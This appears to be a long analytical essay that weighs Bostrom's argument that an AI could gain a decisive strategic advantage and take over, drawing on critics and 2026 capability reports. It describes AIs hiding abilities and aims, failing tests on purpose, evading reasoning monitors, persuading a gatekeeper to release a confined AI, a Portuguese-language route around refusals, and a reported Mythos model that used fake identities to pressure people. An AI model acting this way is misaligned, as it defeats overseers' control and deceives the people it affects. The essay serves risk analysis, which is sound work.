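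A lead in model quality is also not yet a strategic advantage. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic or military benefit unless the winner knows how to turn better AI into results.

### Would an AI use its advantage?

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and on pages 87 to 90 Bostrom considers why it did not use them to rule the world. The United States could in theory have threatened to destroy any foreign nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated this. It could also have given up its monopoly in exchange for a strong international government. It tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology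 under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and rejected the plan.

Bostrom thinks that much of what restrains people might not restrain an AI. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because they value each additional gain less. An AI need not value resources this way, so it might accept a large risk for a chance to control the world. People also follow moral rules that forbid some acts regardless of the benefits, and they hesitate to do something irreversible when they can't foresee the result. An AI might have no such rules and might foresee the result better.

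Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power, 35 of them can then push out the other 25, and a smaller group among the 35 can do the same again. An AI that is a single unified agent does not have this problem. How destructive a takeover would be matters too. World conquest by nuclear war would have been extremely destructive, but a power with much better technology might be able to disarm all other countries without hurting anybody, or persuade their people to lay down their weapons.

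Bostrom acknowledges that the comparison with the United States is loose. He claims only that the country may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one, and Wu thinks its lead over the Soviet Union was too small. If Wu is right, American restraint is poor evidence of how anyone would behave with a decisive advantage. Bostrom's points about risk and moral rules show only that an AI could lack human restraint, and developers can try to build some in. An AI that runs as many copies might also have trouble acting as one agent. Bostrom's point about cost is stronger because it does not depend on the AI's goals, so it applies equally to a human government that controls a superintelligence.

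### Catastrophe without domination

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, points out that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. For example, it might destroy humanity in an attack that also destroyed the AI. This would not count as a decisive strategic advantage, since the AI would not survive to rule, but the human loss would be just as great. Sotala therefore proposes a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines catastrophic as causing serious harm to people's well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

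Peers offer less protection against this kind of harm, because another AI might eventually defeat the attacker but be unable to prevent the attack. However, the range of goals that would give an AI a reason to attack is narrower. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, for instance, would gain nothing from an attack that ended its own calculations.

Peers might also side with each other against people. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo writes that he now thinks less about decisive strategic advantage and more about points of no return. In the discussion below it, he describes powerful AI systems that form a coalition and launch a coup. No member would need to be far ahead of the others, so humanity could lose control even if every system had peers.

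Writers on international security have applied Bostrom's idea to states. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn nuclear deterrence and leave rivals at one state's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave deterrence intact. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. But they warn that fear of such an advantage could itself provoke a preventive war, and that promises of restraint would be hard to believe, since a state could break them once it had the advantage. At RAND, an American policy research organisation, the question remains open. A strategy that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473* lists decisive strategic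 advantage among its five main uncertainties, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, considers how Washington or Beijing might lose power as well as gain it. Rendall and colleagues warn that the winning state might lose control of its superintelligence, which would then hold the advantage itself, as in Bostrom's scenario.

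## Do the superpowers give power, and can preparation stay hidden?

Even if self-improvement becomes explosive and no other AI is close behind, the AI still has to turn its abilities into control over the world (premise 3). It also has to get far enough before anyone who could stop it finds out (premise 4).

### The argument from human dominance

Bostrom bases his case for premise 3 on a comparison between humans and other animals (p. 91). A slight mental advantage lets humans build up knowledge over generations, and by one estimate he cites, they now take 24% of the planet's plant growth. A much larger advantage could make a superintelligence extremely powerful too. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to an average person as that person is to a beetle or a worm (p. 93).

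Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, draws a different lesson from the same history in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book. He points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the larger growth brought no such power. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no dominion. He also doubts that speed matters much. A machine that runs ten times faster only saves time, since the slower one could do the same things given ten times as long.

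MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, argues that saving time is a very large advantage. Bostrom says in an endnote that hardware at least a million times faster than the brain is physically possible. At that speed an AI could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, or 2,700 years in a day, while its opponents would have only that hour or day to respond. As for the elephant, the differences between mammals' brains have little in common with a machine's advantages, such as exact copying and shared memory. These would have been hard for evolution to produce, so their absence in nature is little evidence about what engineers could build.

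Davis is right that power does not rise steadily with brain size. Humans seem instead to have crossed a threshold that no other animal has, which fits Bostrom's claim that a small difference was enough. But this does not show that there is another threshold above the human level. If there isn't, an AI's advantage has to come from doing what people already do, but faster, in more copies and with fewer mistakes. MIRI's point about speed concerns this kind of advantage, so it supports premise 3 better than the comparison with animals does.

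Thinking is only part of research, however. MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may matter more than the AI's speed. If a tenth of the time in a research programme goes on waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking makes the programme only ten times faster, and if half the time goes on waiting, only twice as fast. A better researcher might need fewer experiments or run more of them at once, so the speedup could be larger than these figures. Bostrom agrees in an endnote that access to experimental equipment may limit a superintelligence's advantage if design and modelling can't replace physical tests.

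Grace's reading group raised another doubt in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*. If people became powerful by passing on culture, then power may depend more on better ways to store, find and share knowledge, and less on individual intelligence. One participant argued that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours, and that changes in intelligence can't explain the rise in human power since then. Another answered that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

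The best reply is that computers are very good at sharing knowledge. Whatever one copy of an AI learns, the others can have at once, and no generation has to start again from infancy. A large group of copies could be formidable even if none of them were a genius. But if culture explains most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees, people are in a better position against an AI than chimpanzees were against people. People already have the culture that an AI learns from and can study whatever it discovers in the open, while chimpanzees can't read our books. As with Kokotajlo's competing projects, the AI's advantage would come from what it learned and kept secret.

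### Power depends on the opposition

An agent with no opponents can achieve a great deal with surprisingly little ability. Bostrom makes this precise with the wise-singleton sustainability threshold (p. 100). A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if and only if a patient system that understands existential risk could use it to colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, provided it faced no intelligent opposition or competition. The system can start without some of the abilities it needs, as long as it can develop them.

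Bostrom thinks present-day humanity has enough ability to pass the threshold but lacks unity and enough patience. If people were united and wise, they could put off dangerous technologies such as synthetic biology and machine intelligence until they had improved their education and their collective decisions. They could go slowly because natural threats to human survival are small over the relevant period. He even suggests that people may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire.

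This helps to explain why Bostrom thinks an AI could start with only some of the superpowers and acquire the rest. It does not show that the AI would defeat humanity, because humanity passes the same threshold, and the definition assumes there is no opposition of the kind humanity could offer. When an AI has opponents, the outcome depends on the margin between its abilities and theirs, which is why Bostrom defines the superpowers in relative terms.

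In 2025 Clara Collier used the same idea against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built soon would kill everyone. In an online exchange about the book, she called taking over the world "a two-place function", meaning that success depends on the world as well as on the AI, so no particular IQ is enough by itself. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outdo human experts but can't take over alone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

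Bostrom would agree that no fixed level of intelligence is enough. The dispute is about how long AIs will stay in Collier's intermediate range. In a fast takeoff, an AI might cross it within days, before anyone had organised a response, but progress over several years would give people many chances to adapt. Her objection is therefore most persuasive to people who already doubt an explosive takeoff. It also doesn't rule out the margin eventually becoming so wide that no response would work.

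Help from other AIs may not keep people in charge either. A participant in the same discussion pointed to chess, where a human partner now makes a strong program play worse. If human partners also made AIs worse at defending the world, the best defenders would be AIs acting without human direction, and people would have to trust them.

### The other superpowers in 2026

AI already speeds up AI research, and the evidence on the other five superpowers is uneven. It is strongest for hacking. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach this level:

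- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the standard. In testing, the model found two unknown flaws and chained them together, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of turning known flaws into working attacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 30.3%. OpenAI says exposure to old flaws may have affected these results, and it also tested the model on newer ones.

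By Bostrom's relative standard, Astra seems able to outmatch the defenders of many individual systems, but not all defenders together, partly because defenders can use such models too. OpenAI was reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, so one AI's discovery can also strengthen the defence. An AI that kept its discoveries secret and was far better than any model the defenders had would come much closer to having the superpower.

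An AI's ability in technology research has to be compared with that of the rest of civilization combined. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. It reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein-design workflows. Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario starts with an AI that can design proteins, so its first step now looks much less remote than it did in 2008.

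Reproducing published tools is still much less than outdoing all the world's laboratories. The later steps of Yudkowsky's story, in which simple proteins build ever more advanced nanotechnology, are also harder. Collier asked biologists about the bioengineering in such stories, and all of them were extremely sceptical that it could work without many rounds of slow, real-world experiments. She acknowledges that they may be wrong. Their doubts are about the time and data needed, which greater intelligence can only partly replace.

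According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an attempt at social manipulation by Anthropic's Mythos model. The model created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source software project. This is close to what Bostrom describes, but the attempt does not show how persuasive the model is.

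Escaping confinement may not take superhuman persuasion. Bostrom describes an informal experiment in which a person played a confined AI and had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper, using only text, to release it. The person playing the AI succeeded in three of five trials. Five trials are too few to establish much, and persuading one gatekeeper is far easier than swaying a government.

No AI is near the economic productivity superpower. An AI that outproduced the rest of the world would have more than doubled world output, unless it had displaced other production. Epoch's tests show that models can already do much professional work, but nothing close to either change has happened. But the scenario requires much less, because the AI only needs enough money to pay for computing power and services while it prepares.

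Strategizing is harder to judge. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier wrote that AIs still struggled to form goals and carry out long-term plans. The time horizons METR measures for AI models have since grown quickly, but finishing a long task with a checkable answer is different from making a plan that succeeds against intelligent opponents. The useless evaluation designs that METR got from models suggest that their judgment still lags behind.

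None of this refutes premise 3, because Bostrom expects an intelligence explosion to supply whatever superpowers the AI lacks. But progress has been uneven, and if hacking stays ahead of the other skills, an AI might be able to escape long before it could do without the people who supply its electricity, chips and laboratories.

### Can preparation stay hidden?

An AI that still depended on people would have to avoid alarming them, perhaps for a long time. Davis thinks people could switch it off. He proposes a device inside the machine, out of the AI's reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. This could work on a single machine but would not stop copies running elsewhere. Somebody would also have to realise there was a reason to send the signal.

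The covert phase therefore works only if the AI hides both its abilities and its aims, and its makers miss the signs. It is also more likely to work if no earlier AI has alerted them with a failed attempt. Bostrom argues on pages 116 and 117 that behaving well in a test is useful to an AI whatever its goals, because it leads people to release the AI. A dangerous AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose. There is now evidence that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

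In an endnote, Bostrom identifies a weak point in such a deception. When the AI first realises it should hide something, it has not yet started hiding, so its makers could in principle see the thought. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra might catch such a moment. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning during training and testing, and can trigger a security response that interrupts dangerous activity.

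Monitoring works only while the monitors understand what they read. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose way of thinking changes until the alarms no longer detect dangerous thoughts. They compare this to models that companies trained, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users still found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals.

The preceding phase, recursive self-improvement, also makes concealment less plausible. The AI becomes vastly more capable while the people funding that improvement are measuring it. Unless this took only days, concealment would require them to misread one result after another.

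People who expect gradual progress also argue that weaker systems would reveal the danger first. Collier notes that even *AI 2027* predicts that several competing AIs will become more capable and more power-seeking over several years, which would give people many chances to catch them. In the Mythos incident, the model tried to manipulate people and they found out, which is the sort of warning she has in mind.

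The counter-reply is that a capable AI would wait if it could see that an attempt would fail. The failures people observe would then come mostly from AIs that misjudged their chances, and would be a poor guide to an AI that was waiting. Collier's opponent in the online exchange similarly argued that a failed takeover by a weaker AI might teach people something, but would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier doubts that the difference is so sharp. She sees no reason why lessons from earlier models should be useless if the stronger AI only does more intensely what those models did.

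Waiting can also be risky for the AI. Developers keep replacing their models, so an AI that waits too long may lose its chance to act, and its successor may have different goals. Bostrom suggests on page 119 that an AI might accept its own end if it expected its makers to give the next system similar goals. Otherwise, it would have a reason to act early, when it was more likely to fail and alert everyone. The argument that a capable AI would wait is therefore strongest for one that expects to remain in use or expects its successors to have similar goals.

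Even a clear warning helps only if people act on it, and Bostrom imagines them learning the wrong lesson (pp. 117–118). In his story, driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires on civilians, but smarter versions make fewer such mistakes, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. This stops being true once an AI is smart enough to behave well only while it is too weak to win.

Developers have responded to recent warnings by adding safeguards and continuing their work. After its August announcement, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and tightened security. It released the model broadly on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). This may have been a sensible response to a hacking risk, but it also suggests that premise 4 does not require complete secrecy. Everybody could know that advanced AIs are dangerous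 without knowing that a particular one is preparing to take over. If the takeoff lasted several years, people would probably remain unaware of this only if they repeatedly failed to investigate or act and the AI was skilful.

### Could anything refute the scenario?

Bostrom excludes plans with a foreseeable fatal flaw (p. 96), so critics could object that his scenario is impossible to refute. Whenever they find a fatal flaw in one plan, a defender can answer that the AI would have seen it too and chosen another.

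The rule is legitimate because it is inconsistent to imagine an AI that plans far better than people and then have it lose through a blunder that any reader could spot, as machines often do in science fiction. The rule excludes only plans that people can see are bound to fail. An endnote allows the AI to take a gamble that will probably fail, provided it judges the odds correctly and overlooks no better gamble that people could think of.

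But the rule can't prove that a winning plan exists. A perfect chess player with only a king left will make no foolish moves and can still lose to a competent opponent. A superintelligence might likewise find that its best plan for taking over was unlikely to succeed, or that cooperating with people served its goals better. Bostrom expects that it would think of something we can't, which is most reasonable when its main obstacle is people it can outwit, and less reasonable when every plan faces the same physical obstacle, such as experiments that take months or chips that only people can make.

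Evidence about such shared obstacles can count against the scenario. For example, evidence that every route to control requires years of conspicuous physical work would weaken both premises 3 and 4, however good the AI was at planning.
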